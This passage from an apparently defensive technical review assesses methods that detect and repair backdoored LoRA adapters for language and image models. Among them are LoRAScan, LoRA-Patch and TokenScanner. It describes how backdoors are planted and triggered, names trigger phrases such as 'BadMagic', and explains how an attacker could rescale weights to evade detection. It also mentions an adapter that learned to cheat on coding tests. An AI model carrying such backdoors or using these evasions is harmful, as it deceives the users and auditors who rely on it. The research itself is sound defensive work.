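Some methods look for traces of a backdoor using inputs unrelated to the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two of these alongside their weight-based method. Diff Mining runs the base model and the suspect model on general text and lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raises most often. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two models' internal activations over the first few tokens of such text, then converts the result into a ranked list of words.

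Before Petrowitsch and colleagues modified the backdoors to evade detection, Diff Mining was as good as any other method they tried. A backdoor that makes a model talk about whales may slightly raise the probability of "whale" everywhere, but an attacker can penalise this increase during training. When the researchers did so, the words that revealed the backdoor fell far down the lists of both methods. Their weight-based method was mostly unaffected, but it misses backdoors in matrices that only read from the residual stream. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

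Of the five backdoors, only the one that made the model comply with harmful requests also existed as a LoRA. Refusal words ranked high in a comparison of this LoRA with the base model, but a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers showed that this apparent detection was false. Comparison with the base model alone can show that fine-tuning changed something, but not that the change is a backdoor.

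Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the legitimate differences first. They train a trusted model, which need not be the suspect's own base, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained copy should learn what the suspect does on normal inputs, but nothing about a trigger that the prompts don't contain. They then score new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

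$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation vector in layer $l$ at the end of prompt $x$. High scores should mark the trigger and related prompts, which an auditor can then read. This could help with topic triggers, where no list of prefixes would be enough. However, most of the suspects were not adapters. One suspect was a LoRA fine-tune of OLMo 3 that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which is a hidden behaviour but not a trigger planted by an attacker. The method also takes about as much compute per suspect as a short fine-tuning run.

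An AI agent can choose the inputs itself. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) trained two LoRAs to follow arbitrary rules in a text-based household game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. They then gave an agent a tool that ran the base model and an adapted model on the same game and found the first step where the two acted differently. The agent wrote down the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never the wrong one. Agents that saw only example games, or only the base model, never found either rule.

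Those rules were visible in about 86% of games, but an adapter with a rare trigger would show the agent nothing unusual in ordinary play. Swadha and colleagues' controls also show that such an agent can easily mislead an auditor. The base model won 58% of games with general instructions that an agent wrote from the right adapter, and 52% with instructions written from an adapter for another task. Much of a plausible description may therefore come from the agent's own knowledge of the task.

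Asking the adapted model to describe itself is an unreliable way to find a backdoor. Swadha and colleagues trained a second adapter to make the first write out the instructions it contained. This recovered about 40% of the instructions from adapters that encoded a document directly, but only 1% to 2% from adapters that had learned their behaviour from examples alone, as most backdoored adapters do.

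### The cost of scanning

With 20 probes and 60 injections, Lelle's detector runs the model 1,200 times per adapter, generating at most five tokens each time. This takes little compute for one download, but scanning a hub with 200,000 adapters would take 240 million runs. An adapter that writes long answers would also need many more tokens per run. The weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

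Preparing the test may take more work than running it. The defender needs labelled inputs for the adapter's task and a definition of the wrong answer. A prompt-injection filter can give only one wrong answer to an injection, so its errors are easy to count. To test the adapter that inserted product placement into answers about a competitor, the defender would first have to suspect advertising. Lelle tested one small classification dataset and two triggers, both phrases at the start of a prompt. No probe on the list would have triggered Hepburn's adapter, which responds to confidential data anywhere in a conversation.

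The study is also a single-author preprint, and Lelle has yet to run the full comparison with older detectors. The most useful next test would be whether the thresholds hold for more clean adapters, which others can check because Lelle has published the code. Checking inputs while an adapter is in use avoids having to guess which probes to use, because the attacker has to supply the trigger.

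## LoRAScan and LoRA-Patch: checking inputs and repairing adapters

A user may still be unable to tell whether an adapter has a backdoor after scanning it. Two methods from 2026 are meant to make such an adapter safer to run. LoRAScan checks each prompt and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger. LoRA-Patch instead pushes the model toward refusing harmful requests. LoRAScan did much better in its tests, but both methods have been tried on only a narrow range of triggers.

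### How LoRAScan scores a prompt

An insertion site is a single projection, within one layer, that the adapter changes. At each site, $A$ turns the input vector $h$ for each token into $r$ numbers, $Ah$, and $B$ turns those into a change in the projection's output. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *LoRAScan* that a trigger makes $Ah$ unusually large at a few token positions. Probing an adapter's behaviour before use, as Lelle's detector does, works best when a probe resembles the trigger. LoRAScan instead checks inputs during use, when an attacker would supply the trigger itself.

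Let $M$ be the largest magnitude of $Ah$ among the prompt's tokens and $\bar a$ the average magnitude. The spike score at one site is

$$s = M \ln\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar a}\right).$$

Suppose an ordinary ten-token prompt has nine magnitudes of 1 and one of 2, which gives a score of 2.07. If a trigger raises the largest to 3, the score rises to 3.76. If all ten magnitudes are 3, the score is only 2.08, because none is larger than the others. A high score therefore requires a magnitude that is large and well above the rest.

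LoRAScan works as follows:

1. Run 40 clean prompts through the model with the adapter attached, and compute the spike score at every site. The prompts come from Stanford Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and need no labels.
2. Keep the 5% of sites where the score has the smallest standard deviation. An adapter that changes seven projections in each of 32 layers has 224 sites, so about 11 remain.
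3. Standardise the score at each of these sites, using its mean and standard deviation over the clean prompts, and average the results for each prompt.
4. Set the threshold at the median of the clean averages plus 4.45 times their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median).
5. In use, compute the same average for each new prompt, and reject the prompt before the model writes anything if the average is above the threshold.

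Stable sites are useful because the same spike stands out more there. In the example, the trigger raises the score by 1.69. That is 5.6 standard deviations at a site where the standard deviation is 0.3, but only 1.1 where it is 1.5.

### Results on 75 backdoored adapters

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 adapters, one for each combination of five chat models, five attacks and three backdoor behaviours. The models were DeepSeek 7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OpenChat-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. Each backdoor made its model answer harmful requests (a jailbreak), insert negative phrases or refuse harmless requests.

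LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. The table compares it with three other detectors that reject prompts. ONION looks for words that make a text less fluent. ConfGuard looks for long runs of unusually confident output. BEAT appends the prompt to a harmful request and measures how much the prompt changes the model's tendency to refuse.

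| Detector | Jailbreak triggers rejected | Negative-phrase triggers rejected | Refusal triggers rejected | Clean prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 97.4% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| ONION | 67.1% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 94.4% |
| ConfGuard | 24.3% | 4.2% | 100% | 60.7% |
| BEAT | 33.8% | 19.1% | 0.1% | 93.4% |

The choice of sites strongly affects how many triggered prompts LoRAScan rejects. It rejected only 55% with a random 5% of sites and 81% with all sites. On a server with two A100 graphics cards, setup took about 12 seconds per adapter and each check took about 30 milliseconds.

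Obidov and colleagues also compared LoRAScan with methods that change the model or the way it generates text. The backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts without a defence, 1.5% with LoRAScan and 9% after further training on clean data. With the other six methods, it worked on an average of 91%, which is hard to reconcile with earlier results. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that supplied the attacks, reports that two of these methods, CleanGen and CROW, cut the success rate of refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B to 0.09% and 4.66%. Obidov and colleagues report 96.8% and 100% for the same methods, model and behaviour. Their adapters had stronger backdoors before any defence was applied, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The discrepancy doesn't affect LoRAScan's rejection rate, but it makes the comparison with other methods less reliable.

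The five attacks are also less varied than they sound, because they share three trigger phrases in Li and colleagues' benchmark: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". Three attacks use one phrase each, another requires all three together, and the last responds to any of them. Each phrase is a few tokens long, so it probably causes a concentrated spike. A topic trigger, such as the confidential data in Hepburn's demonstration, could spread its effect over many tokens and score much lower.

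### False alarms on clean prompts

Obidov and colleagues chose their threshold so that about one clean prompt in 1,000 would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution. In the tests, about one in 29 did. A likely reason is that they used the same 40 prompts to choose the sites, standardise the scores and set the threshold. Some of the chosen sites probably varied little on those prompts by chance and vary more on new ones.

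The error rate depends on the model and the backdoor. It was 0.2% for clean prompts given to Llama-2 adapters with a jailbreak backdoor, and 7.3% for those with the negative-phrase backdoor.

A rejected prompt is therefore weak evidence that an adapter has a backdoor. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, then among 100,000 prompts LoRAScan would reject the ten with the trigger and about 3,400 without it. A user could look for a common phrase in the rejected prompts, but most of them would be harmless.

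All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the error rate for benign adapters was not measured. The test prompts were general instructions or harmful requests. An adapter for tax law will mostly get questions about tax law, and it may respond strongly to legal terms that never appear in 40 general prompts. Calibrating on prompts for the adapter's own task might help, but this is untested.

### Evading LoRAScan

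Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could smooth out the spikes by penalising large activations while training the backdoor. They raise this in their ethics discussion, arguing that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risk, but they did not test it. The 98.49% result therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about LoRAScan.

An attacker may not need to retrain the adapter. Multiplying $A$ by 0.01 and $B$ by 100 at one site doesn't change the model's output, but makes every spike score at that site 100 times smaller. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the site becomes much more likely to be among the most stable 5%. An attacker could use this to fill the monitored set with sites where the trigger causes no spike. Ranking sites by standard deviation divided by mean would prevent this, but an attacker could still rewrite $A$ to shrink only the direction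 in which the trigger appears, and adjust $B$ to compensate.

Measuring the signal after $B$ would be a more robust defence, because no such rewrite can change $BAh$. Obidov and colleagues tried a version that reads the signal on the $B$ side, and it still rejected 92.3% of triggered prompts. This version may be the better choice against an attacker who knows the method.

LoRAScan also assumes that $A$ has learned something about the trigger. In LoRI-D, a variant of LoRA, $A$ keeps its random starting values and training changes only $B$. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRI-D adapters with backdoors that worked on 74% of triggered prompts on average. No one has tested whether LoRAScan can detect these adapters' triggers.

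### How LoRA-Patch measures a change in direction

LoRA-Patch focuses on refusal. In each layer, Huo and colleagues average the model's internal activations over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. The difference is the layer's refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply.

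Huo and colleagues compute this direction for the base model with and without the adapter, then measure the cosine similarity between the two. A value of 1 means the adapter left the direction unchanged. In plots for three models, one clean adapter per model stayed fairly close to the base model's directions, while the five backdoored adapters moved further away, especially in the last layers. They conclude that a backdoor distorts the adapter's directions relative to the base model, and that a defender can see this without knowing the trigger.

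Their evidence does not show that the distortion is specific to backdoors. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained LoRAs for three models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, with no poisoned examples. The refusal direction drifted in all three models, and the drift was strong in the deeper layers. For Llama-2, the success rate of harmful prompts, many of them written to get around its safeguards, rose from 6% to 61%. Du and colleagues trained for ten epochs and Huo and colleagues for three, so an ordinary adapter on a hub could drift further than the clean adapters Huo and colleagues plotted.

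All five backdoors also make the model comply with harmful requests, so their shift of the refusal direction is unsurprising. A backdoor that adds product placement or emails data might hardly affect that direction.

### The patch and its effect

For each of the last eight layers, let $b$ be the base model's refusal direction and $c$ the adapted model's, both scaled to length 1. LoRA-Patch takes the part of $c$ that is perpendicular to $b$, scales it to length 1 as well, and calls it $\hat o$. While the model runs, the patch replaces each activation $h$ in that layer with

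$$\hat h = h + 1.1\,b + 0.6\,\hat o.$$

If $b = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $\hat o = (0, 1)$ and the patch adds $(1.1, 0.6)$ to every activation. The patch leaves the weights of the base model and the adapter unchanged, so the backdoor is still in the file and returns if someone runs the adapter without the patch. The PEFTGuard study instead tried to clean adapters by changing the weights.

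The patch is closer to a constant push toward refusal than to a realignment of the adapter with the base model, which is how Huo and colleagues describe it. Adding the same vector to harmful and harmless prompts doesn't change the difference between their averages, so the refusal direction in the first patched layer stays the same. Since $b$ and $\hat o$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the added vector always has length $\sqrt{1.1^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1.25$, even for an adapter whose refusal direction has barely moved.

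Huo and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. They used the same five attacks as Obidov and colleagues, all with jailbreak backdoors. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Model and task | Attack success before | After | Task accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
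| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 73.5% | 42.0% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 78.6% | 71.1% | 80.2% | 79.9% |

LoRA-Patch roughly halves attack success in the best cases and barely reduces it in the worst. It does better than the three alternatives Huo and colleagues tried (further training, pruning and CROW), which had almost no effect on the GSM8K adapters. But the backdoors still work on 40% to 70% of triggered prompts after patching, so the adapters are far from repaired.

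Some of the compliance that remains after the patch may not be due to the backdoor. Li and colleagues found that Mistral-7B complied with 84% of harmful requests before anyone planted a backdoor in it. Huo and colleagues don't report how often their adapters complied without the trigger, before or after the patch, so we can't tell from their results whether the patch suppresses the backdoor or makes the model refuse more harmful requests of every kind.

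Building the patch takes less than 20 seconds for every model and adapter tested (14.8 seconds for Llama-3-8B), not counting the time to load the model. It requires harmful prompts and about 200 harmless ones. Huo and colleagues mainly used harmless prompts from the adapter's own task, but general Alpaca instructions worked better, so a defender doesn't need to know what the adapter is for. On the Llama-3-8B GSM8K adapters, average attack success fell to 23% with Alpaca instructions, compared with 39% with task prompts, and task accuracy was slightly higher.

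A stronger push reduces attack success further but also lowers accuracy. At the strongest setting that Huo and colleagues tried, one attack's success rate fell to 10% and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72% to 66%. The choice of layers also matters, since patching the early or middle layers reduced accuracy to zero.

LoRA-Patch reads activations, so it also works on adapters that store more than $B$ and $A$. It cut the average attack success rate from 83% to 36% on DoRA adapters and from 74% to 25% on LoRI-D adapters.

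Huo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence. They trained backdoored adapters with a penalty for moving the refusal direction away from the base model's. The patch lowered average attack success on these adapters only from 79% to 62%, compared with 79% to 35% for adapters trained without the penalty. The penalty did not noticeably reduce task accuracy or the backdoor's strength before patching, so this evasion requires little beyond extra training time.

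### Patching a benign adapter

LoRAScan checks one prompt at a time, and LoRA-Patch applies its push to every prompt without checking anything, so neither method determines whether an adapter has a backdoor. A user who can't rule out a backdoor will therefore often patch a benign adapter.

On benign GSM8K adapters, the patch changed accuracy from 72.3% to 72.0% for Llama-3-8B, from 70.0% to 70.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.7% to 60.0% for Mistral-7B, so it does very little harm to mathematical performance. The patch might even help if ordinary training has weakened the adapter's safeguards, as it did in Du and colleagues' experiments.

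School mathematics is an easy test, however, because the questions don't resemble harmful requests. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), adding a true refusal direction should make a model refuse even harmless prompts. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) finds that a model's activations for harmless questions that sound dangerous lie between those for safe and harmful questions, and that the dangerous-sounding questions further along the refusal direction need a larger correction before the model will answer. A patched adapter for medicine or computer security might therefore refuse many legitimate questions, but Huo and colleagues did not measure this.

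### After merging

LoRAScan can't run directly on a model once the adapter is merged into the base weights, because the model no longer computes $Ah$ separately. A user who has the right base model could subtract its weights to recover $\Delta W$ and factor it into a new $B$ and $A$, but the new $A$ may not match the original, so the spikes could look different. The version that measures $BAh$ would avoid this problem, apart from rounding errors, but Obidov and colleagues did not test any merged models.

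LoRA-Patch should work after the adapter is merged into the base model, because it uses only the activations of the whole model, which merging barely changes. The user still needs the base model to build the patch, but not to run it. Huo and colleagues tested only adapters loaded alongside their base model.

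## Backdoored image-generation adapters and TokenScanner

Many shared adapters are for image generators rather than language models, and their creators usually advertise a trigger word that users type to make the model draw a particular character or style. A scanner therefore can't treat every strong reaction to a word as a sign of a backdoor. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests every token in the model's vocabulary and compares the reactions with those of ordinary adapters. It detected nearly all the backdoors in its tests and usually ranked the trigger at or near the top of its list of suspicious tokens, but it also flagged about one in nine popular public adapters.

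### From a prompt to an image

A text-to-image diffusion model has a text encoder and a denoising network. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector that also depends on the surrounding words. The denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this network is a U-Net.

The prompt influences the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. These have query, key and value projections like those of a language model, but the queries come from the unfinished image and the keys and values come from the text:

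$$Q = W_Q F, \qquad K = W_K C, \qquad V = W_V C$$

Here $F$ holds the image features at the current step and $C$ holds the token vectors. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that the inputs to the key and value projections depend only on the text. A scanner can therefore compute an adapter's effect on these projections without generating an image, which typically takes dozens of passes through the U-Net.

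An adapter can change the text encoder, the U-Net or both. Changing the text encoder alters the vector that represents a word, while changing the U-Net's key and value projections alters how that vector affects the image.

### Advertised and hidden trigger words

People share image adapters on Hugging Face and on community hubs such as Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study in which Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. Users choose an adapter by its preview images, ratings and download count, add its trigger word to their prompts and set its strength, usually between 0 and 1. They often load several adapters at once, or merge them and upload the result as a new one. They judge quality by eye, so an adapter that produces attractive images gives them little reason for suspicion.

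The platforms screen the preview images of uploads for prohibited content and compare file hashes to catch reposts, but according to Chen and colleagues they don't inspect the weights. The researchers uploaded backdoored adapters to Civitai and Liblib as private files, and all of them passed the checks. The researchers deleted the files after the experiments.

An adapter might draw the video-game character Chun-Li when the prompt contains the advertised word "chunli", and add a company's logo when it contains the undisclosed word "sportswear". Training has tied both words to new visual content, and both can leave the same kind of trace in the weights. The weights don't show which word the author disclosed, so a scanner has to check the adapter's description. Excluding the advertised words helps, but the scanner may still flag a harmless word that an honest author forgot to list.

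An adapter's advertised trigger word can leave a clear trace in its weights. SCOPE, a method from Qiu and colleagues, looks for an adapter's main concept without knowing the trigger word. It searches for prompts whose token vectors line up with the two strongest input directions of each update, then generates images from a shortlist to choose the best prompt. For a Chun-Li adapter, the chosen prompt contained "chunli", and for an adapter of the actor Brad Pitt it contained "brad" and "pitt". The average distance between the resulting images and reference images was 0.114, compared with 0.398 when the search used the weakest directions.

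SCOPE could expose an adapter whose main purpose differs from its description. It is less suited to finding a backdoor, because it looks for one dominant concept and a backdoor is normally a side function. Qiu and colleagues warn that finding nothing is not evidence that an adapter is benign.

### MasqLoRA

In *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Lyu, Xu and colleagues present MasqLoRA, an attack in which an ordinary adjective can serve as a hidden trigger. With one of their adapters, the model draws a car for "a photo of a car" but a cat for "a photo of a cool car". The adapter moves the text encoder's vector for the trigger close to the vector for "cat", so the model responds much as it would to a prompt for a cat.

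The backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. These are averages over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 triggered images for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified what the images showed. Ordinary training on poisoned examples reached only about 5%, because the prompts "car" and "cool car" are so similar that an adapter struggles to learn to produce different images for them. This kind of backdoor therefore takes more skill than Hepburn's six-minute demonstration on a language model.

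On normal prompts, the backdoored adapter's images matched the text almost as well as a benign adapter's, scoring 31.4 compared with 32.4 on a standard measure. A user would probably not notice the difference by looking at the images.

Lyu and colleagues also put backdoors into adapters for six art styles, with "high-quality" as the trigger and six kinds of violent, sexual or disturbing image as targets. These worked 75% to 88% of the time. Many people routinely add phrases like "high-quality" to their prompts, so they would trigger such a backdoor by accident. This would harm more users but also make the backdoor easier to discover. When four backdoored adapters were loaded together, the backdoors still worked 91.6% of the time for objects and 65.5% for styles.

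Lyu and colleagues did not test any existing defence against MasqLoRA. They argue that auditing an adapter with defences that check one prompt at a time would require exhaustive testing. Instead, they compared the similarity the model assigns to two phrases, such as "car" and "cool car", with and without the adapter. The similarity collapsed with a backdoored adapter and hardly changed with a benign one. The comparison works only if the defender tries the right phrase, a limitation it shares with Lelle's probes for language models.

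Chen and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, the classifier that reads whole updates, on their own image backdoors. When it read only the query projections, it labelled every adapter benign. In all the other tests, it caught every backdoored adapter but also flagged benign ones. On backdoors with a familiar target, its accuracy reached 84% at best, when it flagged 16 of 50 benign adapters. On new targets, its accuracy was 62% to 78%, and it flagged 22 to 38 of the 50 benign adapters. On new text attacks, most of its errors had been missed backdoors.

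### How TokenScanner scores a token

TokenScanner relies on the trigger appearing in many of the attacker's training prompts. Each of those prompts changes the update slightly in response to the trigger's vector. The surrounding words differ from prompt to prompt, so their effects tend not to build up, while the trigger's effect does. Liu and Zhang approximate the result as

$$\Delta W \approx g\,\bar h_t^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W h \approx (\bar h_t^{\top} h)\, g,$$

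where $\bar h_t$ is the part of the trigger's vector that stays the same across prompts, $g$ is a fixed output vector and $h$ is the vector of any token being tested. The reaction is strongest for tokens whose vectors point the same way as the trigger's. When Liu and Zhang increased the share of training prompts that contained the trigger, it generally moved up the ranking.

The scan has three steps:

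1. Put every token in the vocabulary into four templates, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing" followed by the token. The text encoder, CLIP, has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens.
2. If the adapter changes the U-Net, multiply the size of the change in the key by the size of the change in the value at each cross-attention layer. The token's U-Net score is the median over layers and templates:

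$$S_{\text{U-Net}}(w) = \operatorname{median}\bigl(\lVert \Delta W_K h\rVert \,\lVert \Delta W_V h\rVert\bigr)$$

3. If the adapter changes the text encoder, measure how far it moves the token's vector. The median over templates is the token's text-encoder score.

The templates matter because a token's vector depends on its context. With bare tokens, TokenScanner caught 58.6% of backdoored adapters. Using one template raised this to 95.0%, and using all four raised it to 96.5%.

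The scores depend on what the adapter does to a vector, so rewriting $B$ and $A$ without changing their product doesn't change the scores. The scan generates no images. It takes about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds for one that also changes the text encoder. These times exclude loading the model and preparing the base model's vectors. At 3.4 seconds each, one machine could scan 868,069 adapters in about 34 days.

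The formula also explains why tokens similar to the trigger score high. If the trigger is "fashion", the vector for "fashionable" points in a similar direction and produces a similar reaction. Fragments of a longer trigger and words with related meanings can score high for the same reason. Liu and Zhang found that most of these tokens also activate the backdoor, much as Lelle's language-model adapters responded to variants of their trigger. A user can therefore confirm a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

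### From token scores to a verdict

For the U-Net, TokenScanner measures how far a few tokens stand out from the next highest:

$$A_{\text{U-Net}} = \frac{\text{sum of the 5 highest token scores}}{\text{sum of the 20 highest token scores}}$$

If all 20 scores are 1, the result is 5/20 = 0.25, the lowest possible value. If the top five are 10, 6, 5, 4 and 3 and the other 15 are 1, the result is 28/43 ≈ 0.65. For the text encoder, the adapter's score is its highest token score.

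TokenScanner then converts each score to a percentile among benign reference adapters that change the same parts of the model. If an adapter changes both parts, TokenScanner uses the larger percentile. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the reference adapters' results, so TokenScanner should flag roughly one benign adapter in ten.

TokenScanner uses this comparison to account for advertised words. Most public reference adapters presumably have such words, so an adapter raises an alarm only if it reacts more extremely than most of them. However, the detector does not use the adapter's description, so its list of suspects can include advertised words as well as hidden ones. The user has to cross off the advertised words and generate images with the rest.

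A variant of TokenScanner that checks individual prompts caught 69% and 76% of triggered prompts for MasqLoRA's object and style backdoors, but at least 94% for each of 13 other attack settings. Liu and Zhang attribute the lower rates to the advertised words in the benign prompts, which also cause strong reactions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts for Chen and colleagues' backdoors also contained advertised words and the variant caught 100% of the triggered ones.

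### Detection and trigger recovery

The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 840 backdoored adapters, 120 for each of seven settings. Two of the settings, concept hijacking and task injection, came from Chen and colleagues' PoisonLoRA. In concept hijacking, a common word adds unwanted content such as a brand logo, and in task injection, a secret password unlocks prohibited images. VillanDiffusion adds a trigger to the end of the prompt. Rickrolling uses characters that look like ordinary letters as triggers, and Liu and Zhang adapted it from full text encoders to LoRA.

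The table gives the share of backdoored adapters that each detector flagged, then the share for which TokenScanner ranked a trigger token first or in the top five.

| Attack | Part changed | TokenScanner | GrainPS | NaviT2I | Ranked first | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | Both | 100% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style | Both | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
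| PoisonLoRA, concept hijacking | U-Net | 95.8% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, task injection | U-Net | 100% | 28.3% | 41.7% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | U-Net | 80.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling, changes an attribute | Text encoder | 100% | 63.3% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, replaces the prompt | Text encoder | 100% | 84.2% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
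| All | | 96.5% | 59.9% | 73.1% | 89.4% | 99.4% |

TokenScanner had an AUROC of 0.960 and a false positive rate of 11.0%, compared with 0.776 and 18.5% for GrainPS and 0.816 and 26.1% for NaviT2I. GrainPS and NaviT2I check prompts, so Liu and Zhang gave them one prompt per adapter, which included the real trigger if the adapter had a backdoor. They still did worse overall, even though a defender would not know the trigger. However, neither was designed to judge adapters, and Liu and Zhang did not compare TokenScanner with PEFTGuard.

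TokenScanner missed 24 VillanDiffusion adapters and five adapters with concept hijacking. Even for VillanDiffusion, the trigger usually ranked high, so an adapter can pass the scan while its trigger is on the list of suspected words. Testing the top five words would be sensible for any important adapter, whether or not it passes.

Using the highest U-Net token score instead of the ratio would have caught every VillanDiffusion adapter. Liu and Zhang rejected this option because those adapters were trained on far more data than typical public ones, and more training data also raises the scores. The detector might have been measuring the amount of training data instead of detecting the backdoor. Their text-encoder score is still a plain maximum, so the same concern applies to it.

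### Matched controls and public adapters

To check for such shortcuts, Liu and Zhang trained 120 benign adapters for each of six attack settings, using the same configuration as the backdoored ones. TokenScanner flagged none of them, so it is unlikely to rely on rank, training length or similar settings. The tests of the one-layer spectral detector did not rule this out. Task injection had no controls because it edits an existing adapter instead of training one.

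The controls may not show whether TokenScanner can distinguish a hidden trigger from a harmless word. Testing this would require a control with a harmless word that appears in the training prompts as often as the trigger does, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls for language models. Liu and Zhang don't say whether their controls had one.

The benign test set consisted of 840 popular public LoRAs, and the detector flagged 92 of them. Liu and Zhang count these as false alarms, but they assumed that the adapters were benign and don't describe checking the flagged ones. Checking the top five words for each flagged adapter would mean testing only 460 words, and it would be one of the first searches for behavioural backdoors in adapters that people use.

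The false positive rate was therefore zero on laboratory adapters and 11% on public ones. Public adapters vary more, and some may react very strongly to their advertised words. On the imagined hub of 200,000 adapters, TokenScanner would catch about 193 of the 200 with backdoors and raise about 21,900 false alarms. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile cuts the false positive rate to 5.2% but also lowers the detection rate to 84.3%.

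### Longer triggers, other architectures and remixes

TokenScanner can detect backdoored adapters that leave the text encoder unchanged, because it also scores the U-Net, but all 29 adapters it missed were of this kind. It doesn't check most of the U-Net, including the layers that process only image features. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could hide an effective backdoor in the unchecked parts.

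When a trigger has several tokens, Liu and Zhang count the scan as successful if it finds any one of them. Finding one is often enough, since many fragments of a trigger activate the backdoor by themselves. But each template contains only one test token, so the scan might miss a backdoor that needs two common words together. Triggers based on a topic or writing style are also untested.

The evidence on newer image generators is limited. Liu and Zhang tried two task-injection triggers and two look-alike characters on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, which use transformers instead of a U-Net. TokenScanner caught all the backdoored adapters at a 10% false positive rate, except those with the trigger "pass=9071". That trigger raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five scores no longer stood out from the top 20. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 made these adapters detectable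 again, but a defender wouldn't know in advance how many tokens to compare.

Both of these models have cross-attention layers that take their keys and values from the text. The FLUX models from Black Forest Labs process text and image together, so the text vectors change as the image develops. TokenScanner would need a different way to compute its scores for FLUX.

An attacker who knows the method might try to spread the reaction over many tokens, which Liu and Zhang did not test. Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on SCOPE, using adapters trained to spread their strength over more directions. Only 4% of the adapters that could still draw their subject evaded SCOPE. This is encouraging, but hiding an adapter's main subject is probably harder than hiding a side function.

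Remixed adapters could be difficult for a different reason. A remix can react to the advertised words of all the adapters in it, and if those words fill the top 20, the hidden trigger will stand out less. Chen and colleagues merged a backdoored adapter with benign ones in up to five rounds on Civitai, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt they tried. TokenScanner has not been tested on remixed adapters.

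## LoRATK: backdoors that survive merging

Merging lets an attacker put a backdoor into a useful adapter that someone else made. It can also spread a backdoor without the attacker's help when a user combines a downloaded adapter with others. In experiments on language models, backdoors often survived merging, although they were weaker in some settings. The most effective backdoors were in the feed-forward block, where PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the one-layer spectral detector would all miss them.

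### Three ways to merge

Suppose two adapters change the same projection, and each $B$ already includes its scaling constant. The most faithful way to combine them is to add their updates:

$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand side puts $B_1$ and $B_2$ side by side and stacks $A_1$ on top of $A_2$, so the sum is also a LoRA adapter. Its rank is at most $r_1 + r_2$, or 32 for two adapters of rank 16.

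Another method adds the factors separately, which works only if both adapters have the same rank:

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

Averaging the factors instead of adding them divides every term by four. The last two terms are cross terms. $B_1A_2$ maps the second adapter's input directions to the first adapter's output directions, a combination that neither author trained. The merged adapter has the same maximum rank as the originals, so you can't tell from its rank that it was merged.

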